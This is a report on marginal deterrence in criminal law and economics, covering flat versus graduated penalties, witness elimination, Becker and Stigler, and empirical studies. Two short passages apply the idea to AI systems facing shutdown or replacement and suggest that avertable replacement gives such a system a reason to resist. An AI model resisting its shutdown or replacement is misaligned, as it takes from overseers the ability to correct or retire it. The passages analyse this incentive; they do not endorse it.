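# Marginal deterrence and agents with nothing left to lose

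## What marginal deterrence is and three ways to have nothing left to lose

Deterrence is the prevention of wrongdoing through fear of punishment. Most discussion of it concerns whether a person will break a rule at all. Marginal deterrence is the part of the threat that gives people who are already breaking a rule a reason to stop short of something worse. If a burglar faces two years for burglary and twenty for wounding the householder, he has such a reason, but he loses it if he faces twenty years either way. Economists use "marginal" to describe the next unit of something, in this case the punishment that a further, worse act would add. The idea goes back at least to the Italian legal reformer Cesare Beccaria in the 1760s, and the economist George Stigler apparently named it in 1970.

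### Expected punishment, gradient and ceiling

Economists who study law enforcement usually start by assuming that a person commits a harmful act if and only if the gain from it exceeds the penalty (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005, *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*). When punishment is uncertain, as it nearly always is, the person compares the gain with the expected punishment, which is the chance of being punished multiplied by the size of the punishment. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974) gives the example of a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine, which is an expected punishment of $100.

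Deterrence depends on how likely offenders think punishment is. The psychologist Tom Tyler concludes in *Perceptual Deterrence* (2025) that this perceived certainty influences behavior more than any other feature of the threat. Those perceptions can be inaccurate. In *Sanctions, Evasion, and Deterrence*, Gauriot and Wisniewska (2026) cite a survey from Queensland, Australia, in which two-thirds of drivers could not identify the lowest speeding bracket a year after the government changed it.

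Marginal deterrence exists to the extent that a worse act carries a higher expected punishment than a lesser one. Polinsky and Shavell's example is a kidnapper deciding whether to kill the captive. Expected punishment depends on both the length of the sentence and the chance of being caught, so a state can discourage the killing by giving kidnappers who kill a longer sentence or by assigning more police to catch them.

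The penalty gradient is how steeply penalties rise with the seriousness of the act. If a polluter's expected fine is $100 for dumping one gallon of waste and $500 for dumping five, dumping more raises the fine. If the expected fine is $500 for any amount, the gradient is flat, and dumping five gallons instead of one adds nothing to it. *Marginal Deterrence at Work*, a study of prison inmates across the US states over 50 years, found that real sentences do lengthen overall as offences get more serious.

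The penalty ceiling is the heaviest penalty available. In Polinsky and Shavell's model it is life imprisonment; elsewhere it is death. The ceiling depends on what a society is willing to do to people. When the economics blog EconLog (2009) reprinted an argument by the economist David Friedman against life sentences for armed robbers, one reader replied that the state could always execute robbers and torture murderers before executing them. A ban on cruel punishments rules that out, so the penalty for the worst act cannot rise any further, and every increase in the penalty for a lesser act narrows the gap between the two.

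### The sheep and the lamb

The proverb "One might as well be hanged for a sheep as a lamb" describes a flat gradient. If stealing either animal leads to the gallows, a thief may as well take the sheep, which has more meat. World Wide Words' *Hanged for a Sheep as a Lamb* gives John Ray's 1678 collection of English proverbs as the earliest known source. The dictionary entry *hanged* includes a version from a few decades earlier that doesn't mention animals, "As good be hanged for a great deal, as for a little."

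English law later went a long way towards making the proverb literally true. The Open University's *The ‘Bloody Code’* describes how Parliament passed more than 200 acts that made crimes punishable by death, most of them against property, so the courts could hang a thief as well as a murderer. Bodleian Libraries' *Executions in Oxford* (2016) counts 14 executions for stealing a horse or a sheep and five for murder in Oxfordshire between 1778 and 1836. Thefts were presumably far more common than murders, so these counts do not measure a thief's risk of being hanged relative to a murderer's.

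Figures from the last years of the capital law give a closer estimate of that risk. In 1832 the MP William Ewart told Parliament that courts in England and Wales had sentenced 162 people to death for sheep-stealing in the previous year, and that one had been executed. Judges routinely sent sheep thieves to the penal colonies instead, according to the ACD Society, a literary society devoted to Arthur Conan Doyle. So a convicted thief could expect to be sent to Australia, even though the statutory penalty was death. Crimes that carry the same penalty in law may be punished differently in practice, so whether marginal deterrence is missing depends on what courts do.

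Parliament abolished the death penalty for sheep-stealing but never set different maximum penalties for sheep and lambs. Under section 10 of the Larceny Act of 1861, which the Irish Statute Book reproduces, stealing a "sheep, or lamb" carried up to fourteen years. A thief in 1862 therefore still had little legal reason to take a lamb instead of a sheep. This mattered much less than before because the maximum was now well short of death, so the thief had a strong legal reason not to kill the shepherd.

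### A robber and a witness

The following figures are invented. A robber has emptied a till, and one witness can identify the robber. The chance of conviction is 60% if the witness lives and 40% if the robber kills the witness. Robbery carries 10 years, and robbery with murder carries 40 years in all. The robber's expected punishment is therefore 6 years (60% of 10) if the witness lives and 16 years (40% of 40) if the robber kills the witness, so killing adds 10 expected years.

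The legislature now decides that robbery is intolerable and raises the sentence for it to 40 years. The robber's expected punishment rises to 24 years if the witness lives but stays at 16 if the witness is dead, so killing the witness now reduces it by 8 years.

| Sentence for robbery | Sentence for robbery with murder | Expected years, witness lives | Expected years, witness killed | What killing adds |
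|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 6 | 16 | +10 |
| 26⅔ | 40 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| 40 | 40 | 24 | 16 | −8 |

The middle row shows that the incentive reverses well before the two sentences are equal. Because a living witness makes conviction one and a half times as likely, the sentence for murder must be more than one and a half times the sentence for robbery to discourage the killing at all. Friedman's remark, in the passage on EconLog, that equal sentences make the extra punishment for murder zero is therefore right only if the murder doesn't change the chance of conviction. Here the murder lowers that chance, so the extra punishment is negative. It would be positive if the police hunted murderers so hard that the chance of conviction rose to 70%. Expected prison time would then be 28 years for killing the witness and 24 for leaving the witness alive, even with identical sentences.

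Killing a victim or bystander to lower the chance of conviction for another crime is called witness elimination. The example overstates the case by making it look inevitable under the harsher law. It assumes a robber who knows the odds, who dreads the fortieth year in prison as much as the first, and who has no aversion to killing itself, which is untrue of most people, including most robbers.

The harsher law also leads some people to give up robbery, because the lowest sentence a robber can expect has risen from 6 years to 16 if he is prepared to kill and 24 if he is not. The participation effect is this change in how many people offend when penalties change. The escalation effect is the change in how serious the offences are among those who still offend. In this example, the participation effect reduces killings and the escalation effect increases them, and we can't tell from these figures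 whether total deaths rise or fall.

### Three ways to have nothing left to lose

The phrase "nothing left to lose" covers at least three situations, and each takes away something different.

The robber under the 40-year law is an example of the first case, because the lesser crime already carries the maximum sentence. This removes marginal deterrence but leaves ordinary deterrence in place, since a would-be robber can keep all 40 years of freedom by not committing the robbery. Even after the robbery, he still has something to lose if the police have not yet caught him, because he has a 40% chance of never going to prison and may do a good deal to protect it.

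A prisoner may instead already be serving the maximum sentence. Suppose someone is serving life without parole in a place that has no death penalty. If this prisoner attacks a guard, a court can add twenty years to the sentence, but the prisoner will never serve them. The threat of more prison time therefore can't deter any later offence, petty or grave, and good behaviour can't earn an earlier release. The prison can still give or withhold things such as visits, paid work or time out of the cell. These make up the prisoner's residual stake, which is whatever an agent can still lose or gain after its main penalty is fixed.

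A person can also have nothing left to lose because a penalty will come whatever they do, even if it is not the maximum penalty. If a landlord charges every departing tenant the same cleaning fee, the fee gives no tenant a reason to scrub the oven, whether it is £50 or £5,000. Because the penalty doesn't depend on conduct, it deters neither the lesser act nor the worse one. An AI system faces this kind of penalty, called unconditional replacement, if it has any stake in continuing to run and its operators will shut it down or replace it on a fixed date however it behaves.

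Scholars of international relations study this problem in threats between states. In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion to *The Art of Coercion*, the political scientist Reid Pauly argues that a threat works only if the pain depends on what the target does. A government that expects bombs or sanctions even if it complies has little reason to comply. According to Brown University's summary of the book, strong states succeed at coercion only about a third of the time, which Pauly explains by saying that their targets often don't believe compliance will spare them. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* argues that power is part of the problem, because it makes a state's threats easier to believe but its promises of restraint harder to believe.

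Brazilian mayors can serve at most two consecutive terms, so a second-term mayor must leave office at the next election however honest the administration has been. Using audits of local governments, Ferraz and Finan (2010) found in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* that mayors who could still win re-election misappropriated 27% fewer resources than mayors who could not. The gap was wider where the courts were less likely to punish corruption, which is what one would expect if the risk of prosecution still restrained mayors who had no re-election to lose. Second-term mayors also have more experience of office, which might make theft easier, but that would not obviously explain why the gap depended on the courts.

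### Why a missing deterrent is not yet a motive

None of these situations gives anybody a reason to do harm. If a person acts when the gain exceeds the penalty, they still need something to gain when the penalty is zero. A life prisoner who has no further sentence to fear still needs a motive to attack a cellmate, such as a quarrel, a debt or a reputation to keep up. Mayors in Brazil could gain from taking public money in either term, but those in their second term had one less restraint because it was their last.

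The robber's case mixes the two things, but a little more arithmetic separates them. Under the original law, killing the witness adds 30 years to a sentence that the robber has a 40% chance of serving, which adds 12 expected years. It also lowers the chance of serving the 10 years for robbery by 20 percentage points, which removes 2 expected years. The net deterrent is the 10 years in the table. After the legislature raises the sentence for robbery to 40 years, killing the witness no longer adds to the sentence, and the lower chance of conviction removes 8 expected years, four times as many as before.

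The second change depends entirely on the chance of escape. Suppose that a camera has filmed the whole robbery and conviction is certain with or without the witness. The robber then faces 40 years whether or not he kills, so the law doesn't deter him from killing, but it doesn't give him a motive to kill either. Thomas More's *Utopia* described both the missing deterrent and the motive in 1516. In the 1684 translation reproduced on the quotation site WIST, the robber turns to murder because the punishment is the same and because there is "less danger of discovery" once the best witness is gone.

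The same distinction applies to AI systems, whose replacement can be unconditional or avertable. A planned shutdown or replacement is avertable if the system could prevent or delay it. Only avertable replacement gives the system something to gain by resisting.

Speeding fines in Queensland allow a nearly direct comparison between penalties that people can escape and penalties that they cannot. The registered owner of a speeding car receives the fine and the penalty points, and can pass both on by naming another driver. In July 2022 the state more than doubled the fine for driving 11 or 12 km/h over the limit and raised the penalty from one point to three. Twelve points in three years are enough to put a licence at risk. Mobile cameras may photograph a car from behind, so it can be unclear who was driving. Among owners caught by those cameras in that speed band, Gauriot and Wisniewska found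 that the share who named somebody else rose by roughly 30 to 60% over the following months, from a base of under 2%. They found no systematic rise for fixed cameras, which photograph the driver's face. Among drivers caught by fixed cameras in the same band, the share who reoffended within a year fell by 4.6 percentage points, from about 35%. The evidence on blame-shifting is only suggestive, because the jump at the date of the reform itself misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.112) and the records do not show which nominations were false.

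The stakes are higher when escaping means leaving an injured person in the road. French and Gumus (2024), in *Hit-and-Run or Hit-and-Stay?*, studied traffic deaths in all 50 US states from 1982 to 2008, when most states lowered the legal blood alcohol limit for drivers from 0.10 to 0.08. They found that the stricter limit was associated with 8.3% more deaths in hit-and-run crashes, with no similar rise in other traffic deaths. This is probably because a drunk driver who flees takes the evidence away and has time to sober up. French and Gumus suspect this but cannot confirm it, as a statement from Florida Atlantic University acknowledges. Some states also had a lighter penalty for fleeing. Until 2013 the maximum in Texas for leaving the scene was 10 years, half the maximum for killing somebody while driving drunk. Texas then made the two penalties equal for fatal crashes, but a driver who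 is sober by the time the police arrive is still harder to convict of drunk driving.

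## The case for penalties that rise with the harm

### From Montesquieu to Bentham

In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), the French political philosopher Montesquieu compared how several countries punished robbers. He wrote that China cut robbers to pieces if they also murdered but punished other robbers less severely, so robbers there never murdered. Russia punished robbery and murder alike, he wrote, so robbers there always murdered, because the dead tell no tales. Montesquieu thought France made the same mistake as Russia with its highwaymen. English robbers could hope for transportation to the colonies only if they had not murdered, and he believed this kept them from killing.

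This is poor evidence. Montesquieu never visited China or Russia, "always" and "never" can't be right, and the countries differed in far more than their penalties. The English example does add something, because both crimes carried the death penalty there and the difference in expected punishment came from the chance of mercy, much as it later did for the sheep thieves whom judges sent to Australia.

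Beccaria gave two arguments in *On Crimes and Punishments* (1764). The first is that if the law punishes two unequal crimes equally, it does nothing more to deter the worse one, and people will commit it whenever they gain more from it. A legislature could fix this by raising the penalty for the worse crime. The second is that a savage punishment for one crime gives the offender a strong reason to commit others to escape it, as when a robber kills a witness. A milder punishment for the first crime would weaken that reason, even if the gap between the two penalties stayed the same. Beccaria also saw that even a cruel state cannot raise penalties indefinitely, because the human body can suffer only so much.

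The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham turned these ideas into rules for legislators in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). When a person could commit either of two offences, the penalty for the greater one should be "sufficient to induce a man to prefer the less." He applied the same reasoning within a single offence. If the law punishes a man no more for giving you ten blows than for giving you five, the last five go unpunished, and he has no reason to forgo the pleasure of giving them. Bentham also said that punishments should be heavier where they were less certain, but he did not ask how certain a state should try to make them.

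### Becker's cheap deterrent

Economists largely neglected the subject after Bentham until 1968, when Gary Becker published *Crime and Punishment*. Becker treated the chance of catching offenders as something the state buys by paying for police and courts, and asked how much the state should buy.

Criminals in this theory have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. A person commits an offence if it promises more than the same time and effort would bring elsewhere. If the offence brings in Y, the chance of conviction is p and the punishment is as bad as losing f, its expected value to the offender is

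pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y),

where U measures how much the person values each outcome. Raising either p or f lowers this sum, so the state can deter people with either. But raising p takes more police officers and more trials, while a legislature can raise a fine almost for free.

Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, suppose that the fine for an offence is $4,000 and the state catches 25% of offenders. If the state raises the fine to $10,000 and catches only 10%, the expected fine is still $1,000. People who care only about the expected fine behave as before, and the state saves money on police. It can keep raising the fine and catching fewer offenders until the fine takes everything the offender owns. Becker only suggested this result, and much of his analysis assumes smaller fines. Polinsky and Shavell were among the economists who stated it explicitly in 1979.

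The argument extends to prison, because locking up one offender in ten for ten years takes as many prison places as locking up one in five for five years, and needs fewer detectives. *Criminal choice, nonmonetary sanctions and marginal deterrence* (Wilde 1992) describes the extreme case, in which a large enough penalty would deter everybody. The state should then make the chance of capture tiny and the penalty enormous for every crime. Nobody would offend, so the state would never have to carry out the penalty, and its cost wouldn't matter.

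Bond and Hagerty (2009), in *Preventing crime waves*, call Becker's argument compelling but troubling because it doesn't match actual criminal codes, almost all of which set different penalties for different acts.

Some reasons to keep penalties below the maximum are unrelated to marginal deterrence. People who dislike risk suffer more from a small chance of ruin than from a likely but modest fine, and Polinsky and Shavell count that suffering as a loss. The first years in prison may also hurt more than later ones, partly because of the stigma and partly because people care less about distant years. If so, ten years is less than twice as bad as five, and a state that doubles the sentence while halving the chance of capture loses some deterrence. Becker himself reported that people with judicial experience commonly believe the chance of conviction matters more than the size of the punishment.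 These points would favour moderate penalties even if there were only one kind of crime, so they don't explain why penalties should rise from one crime to the next.

### Stigler's reply

Becker's own limit on punishment came from counting an offender's gain as a benefit to society, which made some offences worth allowing. In his 1970 reply, Stigler saw no evidence that society puts any positive value on what people gain from murder, rape or arson. But rejecting Becker's limit makes it harder to explain why penalties should stop short of the maximum, because, as Polinsky and Shavell observe, penalties should tend to be higher if offenders' gains do not count. Stigler based his explanation on the offender's choice between crimes.

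If the state executes people for a minor assault as well as for murder, the law gives an assailant no reason to stop short of murder. If the state cuts off a thief's hand for taking five dollars, "he had just as well take $5,000." Such a law might nearly abolish petty theft, since hardly anyone would risk a hand for five dollars, but the remaining thieves would be after a great deal of money.

Stigler pointed out that the same problem appears in Becker's formula. If the probability and severity of punishment stay fixed while the gain from the crime grows, the expected value of the crime keeps growing, so the offender should always choose the biggest haul. Many small thefts also expose a thief to capture more often than one large theft does. If each theft carries a 10% chance of capture, ten thefts carry a 65% chance of at least one capture. A thief who wants a given sum therefore has a reason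 to take it all at once, and penalties have to offset that as well.

Stigler's condition for marginal deterrence is that expected penalties rise at least as fast as expected gains, so that a larger crime never leaves the criminal better off. Suppose a criminal commits S crimes a year and takes Q from each one that succeeds. A fraction p of them succeed (p now stands for success, where in Becker's formula it stood for conviction), and the rest end in a punishment F. Then, for every size of crime Q,

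d(pSQ)/dQ ≤ d[(1 − p)SF]/dQ.

The left side is how much the criminal's expected takings rise if each crime becomes slightly bigger, and the right side is how much the expected punishment rises.

Suppose a thief can steal $1,000 or $2,000, and the police catch 10% of thieves and recover the money. The thief's expected takings are then $900 or $1,800. If the punishment for either theft is as bad as losing $8,500, its expected cost is $850, so the smaller theft is worth $50 to the thief and the larger one $950. To remove this $900 advantage with a 10% chance of capture, the state has to make the punishment for the larger theft $9,000 worse, equivalent to losing $17,500. Alternatively, it can leave the punishment alone and catch about 19% of those who steal $2,000.

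Stigler expected states to use both methods, since they pursue larger crimes more tenaciously. Owners of large properties also hire their own guards. For these reasons he thought public penalties for theft need not grow in proportion to the sum stolen.

The same reasoning covers the step from no crime to a first crime. Stigler noted that convicting innocent people encourages crime, because it reduces the extra punishment people can expect for committing one. If courts convicted people at random, punishment would not deter crime, because committing a crime would not change a person's chance of being punished.

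Stigler's condition ties penalties to what the criminal gains, which may be less than what the victim loses. Cash is worth the same to both, but a thief who sells a stolen wedding ring will probably get much less than the owner would pay to have it back. Polinsky and Shavell show that penalties tied to harm also create marginal deterrence. If the expected fine always equals the harm, anyone who does more harm can expect to pay that much more, and the state doesn't have to know what each offender stands to gain. Some people would still choose the worse act, but only if their extra gain exceeded the extra harm. That may be acceptable for pollution, but hardly for murder if, as Stigler thought, the murderer's gain counts for nothing.

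### One patrol for many offences

A follower of Becker could still propose giving every crime the maximum penalty and deterring the worst ones with extra policing. This works only if the police can set the chance of capture separately for each crime, and often they can't. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, a roadside officer may notice drivers who litter as well as those who speed or run a red light.

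Suppose this officer catches 10% of all offenders, whatever their offence, and the highest possible fine is $10,000. The expected fine for the worst offence is then $1,000. Suppose also that littering does $100 of harm, so a $1,000 fine, with an expected value of $100, is about right. By Becker's reasoning, the state should raise the littering fine to $10,000 and cut patrols until the officer catches only 1% of litterers. But the officer would then catch only 1% of the worst offenders too. Their expected fine would fall from $1,000 to $100, and the state could not raise their fine to compensate because it is already at the maximum. The state therefore has to patrol enough to deter the worst acts, and with that much patrolling the minor acts don't need the maximum penalty.

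This argument holds even if each person commits only one kind of harmful act, such as littering or speeding. *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts* (1992) finds that penalties may need to rise even more steeply when the same person can choose between acts. It also finds that the case for graduated penalties fails if police can target each act separately.

Wilde's *Criminal Choice, Nonmonetary Sanctions, and Marginal Deterrence* (1989), an earlier version of the 1992 article, reaches a more cautious conclusion. In its most general form, its model of penalties across different crimes does not imply that more harmful crimes should receive heavier penalties. Special cases do imply it, and Wilde leaves readers to judge whether those cases are reasonable. The result also requires that crimes share the cost of enforcement, so that the same spending helps to catch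 several kinds of offender, but shared enforcement alone does not guarantee it.

### What a gradient costs

If the worst crime already carries the heaviest penalty available and the state cannot vary the chance of capture, it can make the expected penalty rise more steeply with harm only by punishing lesser crimes less. Some people who would otherwise have obeyed the law will then commit those lesser crimes.

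Two hypothetical factories stand beside a river. The small one never has more than a barrel of waste, and can save $3,000 by dumping it. The large one can save $6,000 by dumping a barrel or $15,000 by dumping a tankful. A barrel does $4,000 of harm and a tankful does $20,000. The state sets the expected fine for a tankful at $10,000, the highest it can impose. The table shows what happens as the state lowers the expected fine for a barrel.

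| Expected fine for a barrel | Small factory | Large factory | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | dumps nothing | dumps a tankful | $20,000 |
| $3,000 | dumps nothing | dumps a tankful | $20,000 |
| $500 | dumps a barrel | dumps a barrel | $8,000 |

The large factory makes $5,000 from a tankful after the expected fine, so it will settle for a barrel only if the expected fine for a barrel is below $1,000. Stopping the small factory takes an expected fine of at least $3,000, so no fine for a barrel can do both. The $500 fine is the better choice here, but if there were five small factories for every large one, the $500 fine would lead to $24,000 of harm, compared with $20,000 under the higher fines. The state would not face this conflict if it could raise the expected fine for a tankful to $15,000.

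Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, worked out the best penalties when people choose how much of a harmful activity to do and the state monitors every level of it at the same rate. Among the less harmful acts, the expected penalty should rise by less than the harm does, and the state should legalize some very minor acts. Among the more harmful acts, the added penalty may be larger or smaller than the added harm, depending on how the cost of monitoring compares with the cost of prosecution and punishment. Bond and Hagerty point out that, under this schedule, some people do harm that the state would deter if it didn't need to steer others away from worse acts.

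A steeper gradient is worthwhile if the escalation effect prevents more harm than the participation effect adds. On the escalation effect, *Marginal Deterrence at Work* links steeper sanctions to less severe crimes in data from US states. Bond and Hagerty argue that the balance also depends on how much crime there already is. Police forces and tax offices can't hire at short notice, so each offender's chance of capture falls when many people offend at once.

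The model has two people, who can each commit no crime, a moderate crime or a severe one, and an authority that can investigate only one of them. If both behave the same way, each has a 50% chance of being investigated. If only one offends, the authority's imperfect clues point to the offender more often than not, say 90% of the time. With a maximum penalty of ten years, someone who commits a severe crime alone faces an expected sentence of nine years, but if both commit one, each faces only five. If the crime is worth seven years in prison to each person, each will commit it if the other does and abstain if the other abstains, so the same law can produce either a crime wave or no crime.

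A lighter penalty for the moderate crime draws people away from the severe crime during a crime wave, but it also tempts people to offend when nobody is offending. Bond and Hagerty prove that some reduction in the penalty for moderate crime always does more good than harm if a crime wave occurs whenever one is possible. If the low-crime outcome instead occurs whenever it is possible, the reduction often does more harm than good, and the state does best to impose the maximum penalty for both crimes.

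## The case that flat or maximal penalties do little damage

Punishing a lesser crime as heavily as a worse one may do less damage than Beccaria and Stigler feared, for three reasons. The police may catch the worst offenders more often, so that expected punishment still rises with harm. The heavy sentence may deter enough people to outweigh any harm from the rest committing worse crimes. Finally, offenders may know and care so little about the length of sentences that making them equal doesn't change their behavior.

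### Catching the worst offenders more often

When robbery and robbery with murder both carry 40 years, killing the witness helps a robber only if it makes prison less likely. In the earlier example, robbers who left the witness alive had a 60% chance of conviction. Killing the witness no longer helped the robber once detectives raised the chance of conviction for killers from 40% to 70%.

Friedman and Sjostrom (1993) generalize this in *Hanged for a Sheep*. Even if expected punishment should rise with the seriousness of a crime, they argue, that implies harsher sentences for worse crimes only if offenders are equally hard to catch whatever they have done.

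Shavell (1991), in *Specific Versus General Enforcement of Law*, found that if the police direct separate efforts at each crime, extreme sentences for every crime are usually best. *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts*, also by Shavell, reaches the same result for people who can choose between crimes. In the robbery example, the state could keep both sentences at 40 years but convict only 15% of robbers who leave the witness alive. Those robbers could expect 6 years and those who kill 16, the same as under the original law, which set a 10-year sentence for robbery. The state would also spend much less investigating robberies. But the police would have to turn away witnesses ready to name the robber, and it is hard to imagine a force doing that.

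A murder squad, unlike a roadside patrol, starts work only after someone has died, so murder is probably the crime for which a higher chance of capture can best replace a longer sentence. But detectives first have to make up for the loss of the witness's evidence. In the example, they would have to raise the conviction rate for robbers who kill from 40% to more than 60% to remove the incentive to kill.

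A high conviction rate for murder in general would not show whether killing a witness helps a robber escape conviction, because many murderers are relatives or acquaintances of the victim and are easy to identify. Finding out would require comparing a robber's chance of conviction if the witness is dead with the same robber's chance if the witness is alive, which crime statistics do not record.

Even when every crime carries the same sentence, the way investigators choose cases may make expected punishment rise somewhat with severity, without anyone planning it. In Bond and Hagerty's two-person model, the authority investigates whichever case looks graver. Suppose that both the moderate and the severe crime carry ten years in prison, and that the other person has committed the severe one. Someone who also commits the severe crime has a 50% chance of being investigated, and so faces five expected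 years. Someone who stops at the moderate crime looks less suspicious and might have a 30% chance, which means three expected years.

A two-year difference in punishment may not be enough to make an offender choose the moderate crime over the severe one. If the severe crime is worth seven years in prison to the offender and the moderate crime half as much, the severe crime leaves a net gain of two years and the moderate crime only half a year. Bond and Hagerty show that when the authority's clues are poor, flat maximum penalties never lead both people to settle for the moderate crime. They either commit the severe crime or commit none. Better clues lower the moderate offender's risk of punishment relative to the severe offender's, so there is less need for the sentences to differ.

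Extra investigators can have the opposite effect. Someone who commits a severe crime while everyone else commits moderate ones already stands out, so extra investigations mostly reach the moderate offenders. This narrows the difference in risk between the two crimes. Bond and Hagerty find that, under some conditions, more investigators per person make severe crime more likely, although they also make it more likely that nobody offends. Under the same conditions, better information about whom to investigate does not make severe crime more likely. They suggest that officers on foot may get more of this information from residents than officers in cars do.

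### Fewer robbers, more killers

Suppose that 1,000 people rob shops in a year and 2% of them kill a witness, causing 20 deaths. The legislature then introduces the flat 40-year sentence, and 300 of the robbers give up robbery. Deaths rise only if more than about 2.9% of the remaining 700 kill a witness. If 2.5% do, for example, there are 17 or 18 deaths, so the law saves two or three lives even though the remaining robbers are more likely to kill.

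This depends on which robbers the law deters. If none of the 300 who give up robbery would have killed anyone, all 20 killings still happen. The share of robbers who kill rises to 2.9% only because there are fewer robbers, and the law saves no lives. If it also pushes even one robber into killing, deaths rise. A heavy sentence for robbery saves lives only if some of the people it deters would otherwise have killed.

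It also depends on how many give up. Economists measure this with an elasticity, the percentage change in crime for each 1% increase in the sentence. *The Deterrence Effect of Prison* (Lee and McCrary, 2009) lists earlier estimates between −0.06 and −0.74, and concludes from its own data that the elasticity for young offenders is no stronger than −0.13. The table applies three of these figures to the invented robbers, whose sentence has risen from 10 years to 40. The −0.40 comes from the economist Steven Levitt's work on juvenile violent crime across US states, and the −0.74 from a mass release of prisoners in Italy.

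| Elasticity | Robbers left out of 1,000 | Share who kill at which deaths stay at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.13 | 835 | 2.4% |
| −0.40 | 574 | 3.5% |
| −0.74 | 358 | 5.6% |

These elasticities apply only roughly to a sentence four times as long, but a fall to 700 robbers would require an elasticity of about −0.26, twice the strongest that Lee and McCrary consider consistent with their data. At −0.13, the benefit in lives disappears if four more of every thousand robbers kill. There would still be fewer robberies, which matters to shopkeepers, and someone who gave that enough weight could accept a few more deaths.

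Long sentences can also reduce crime by keeping offenders locked up, which criminologists call incapacitation. Lee and McCrary found that people arrested just after turning 18 committed fewer new offences within 30 days than people arrested just before, and they attribute the difference to adult courts keeping more people in custody. Raising the sentence for robbery from ten years to 40 could therefore reduce robbery even if it deterred nobody. But the extra 30 years start only after the first ten, and many robbers would have given up by then anyway.

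In Bond and Hagerty's model, a lighter sentence for a lesser crime can lead people to stop committing crimes, whereas the participation argument assumes that it draws more people in. Suppose that the severe crime is worth 5.2 years in prison to each of the two people and the moderate crime 2.6. With ten years for either crime, both may commit the severe one, since each then expects five years, slightly less than the crime is worth. If the state cuts the sentence for the moderate crime to seven years, each does better by switching to it while the other still commits the severe crime, because a 30% chance of seven years is an expected sentence of only 2.1 years. Once both have switched, each has a 50% chance of investigation and expects 3.5 years for a crime worth 2.6, so both stop committing crimes.

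Friedman and Sjostrom find no general rule for how the possibility of a worse crime should affect the best penalty for a lesser one. There is some presumption that it should lower the penalty, but it can also raise it. Robbery might be a case where it raises the penalty, because preventing a robbery also removes the motive to kill a witness. If most robbers who kill would have killed under any sentence, preventing robberies may be the best way to protect witnesses. Friedman and Sjostrom also find no necessary relation between the punishments for two crimes that are partial substitutes, as when a thief who takes up burglary shoplifts less but doesn't stop.

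### Offenders who do not count the years

In Florida, someone who commits a crime the day before turning 18 normally goes to juvenile court. The same crime a day later leads to adult court, where the expected time in custody is much longer. Wages, habits and the skill of the local police do not change overnight, so a sudden drop in crime at the birthday would be a response to the harsher punishment. Lee and McCrary looked for such a drop in the exact dates of felony arrests between 1995 and 2002, following young people whom the police had already arrested before they turned 17. The odds of offending fell by about 1.8% at the birthday, and the data rule out a fall of 11% or more.

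Arrest records could hide a real drop in crime if the police were more willing to arrest adults than minors. A survey avoids that problem. Roodman (2017), in *Deterrence Is De Minimis*, a review for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, describes the economist Randi Hjalmarsson's study of about 9,000 young Americans who reported their own crimes each year. Only thefts of $50 or less fell noticeably when respondents reached the age at which their state treated them as adults, and that fall could easily have been chance (p = 0.11).

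Lee and McCrary explain their result by short time horizons. Suppose a robber counts the first year of a sentence as 1 and each later year as half the one before. Ten years then add up to 1.998 and forty years to 2.000, so the robber barely distinguishes between them. A 40-year sentence for robbery deters this robber no more than a 10-year sentence did. It also creates no new reason to kill the witness, because under either law killing the witness lowers the chance of prison from 60% to 40%, and so lowers the expected weight of the sentence from 1.2 to 0.8. Flattening the penalties does no damage here because the longer sentence for murder was not deterring the robber from killing.

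The same robber would still respond to a higher chance of conviction. If killing the witness raised that chance to 70%, killing would carry a weight of 1.4, more than the 1.2 for leaving the witness alive. Lee and McCrary find that their data are compatible with a moderate response to the chance of capture, with an elasticity of around −0.25, but only if offenders are so impatient that the length of the sentence hardly matters to them. Raising the chance of capture for worse crimes deters such people far more than lengthening the sentences for those crimes.

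Offenders' impatience also undermines the case for harsh sentences. If forty years deter no more robbers than ten, the legislature cannot count on 300 of them giving up, and the longer sentence only keeps robbers locked up for longer, at great expense. Someone who argues both that heavy penalties deter robbery and that flat ones don't encourage killing must assume that people weigh the sentence when they decide whether to rob but ignore it when they decide whether to kill. That is possible, since a robber may plan for a week and then shoot in a panic. But a robber who faces a witness and a life sentence may also think harder about prison than he did when he planned the robbery.

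More recent official reviews also find that harsher sentences add little deterrence. The Sentencing Council's *Reconceptualising the effectiveness of sentencing* (2024), written for England and Wales, reports no robust evidence that more severe sentences deter more. It calls the effect of added severity "marginal deterrence", a different use of the term from the one in this report. It suggests more research on offences that people do not commit in the heat of the moment or that bring financial gain, such as fraud and firearms importation, because the threat of punishment might be a better deterrent for them. The US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* says that short to moderate prison sentences may deter, but that longer ones have only a limited additional effect.

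A threat of punishment can fail because people don't expect to be punished. In 1967 Britain made it a crime to drive with more than 0.08% alcohol in the blood, and deaths and serious injuries on weekend nights dropped sharply before climbing back towards the old level. The researcher H. Laurence Ross, whose work Roodman summarises, suggested that publicity had led drivers to overestimate the risk of getting caught until they learned otherwise from experience. In 1970 the police gave one breath test for every two million miles driven.

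The Italian release is the strongest evidence that sentence length can matter. In August 2006 Italy freed about 22,000 prisoners, 36% of the total, by suspending up to three years of their sentences. Anyone who committed another fairly serious crime within five years would have to serve the suspended time on top of the new sentence. Two people with the same original sentence could leave prison on the same day with different amounts of suspended time. Over the next seven months, each extra month of suspended time lowered the chance of returning to prison by 0.16 percentage points. Those with more suspended time had also spent less time in Italy's overcrowded prisons, which might have made them less likely to reoffend. Roodman judges deterrence the more likely explanation.

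These former prisoners had received a personal warning, whereas most people have at best a vague idea of how the legislature has changed sentences. So the weak effects elsewhere may come partly from ignorance, and a flat penalty could do more damage among people who know exactly what they face.

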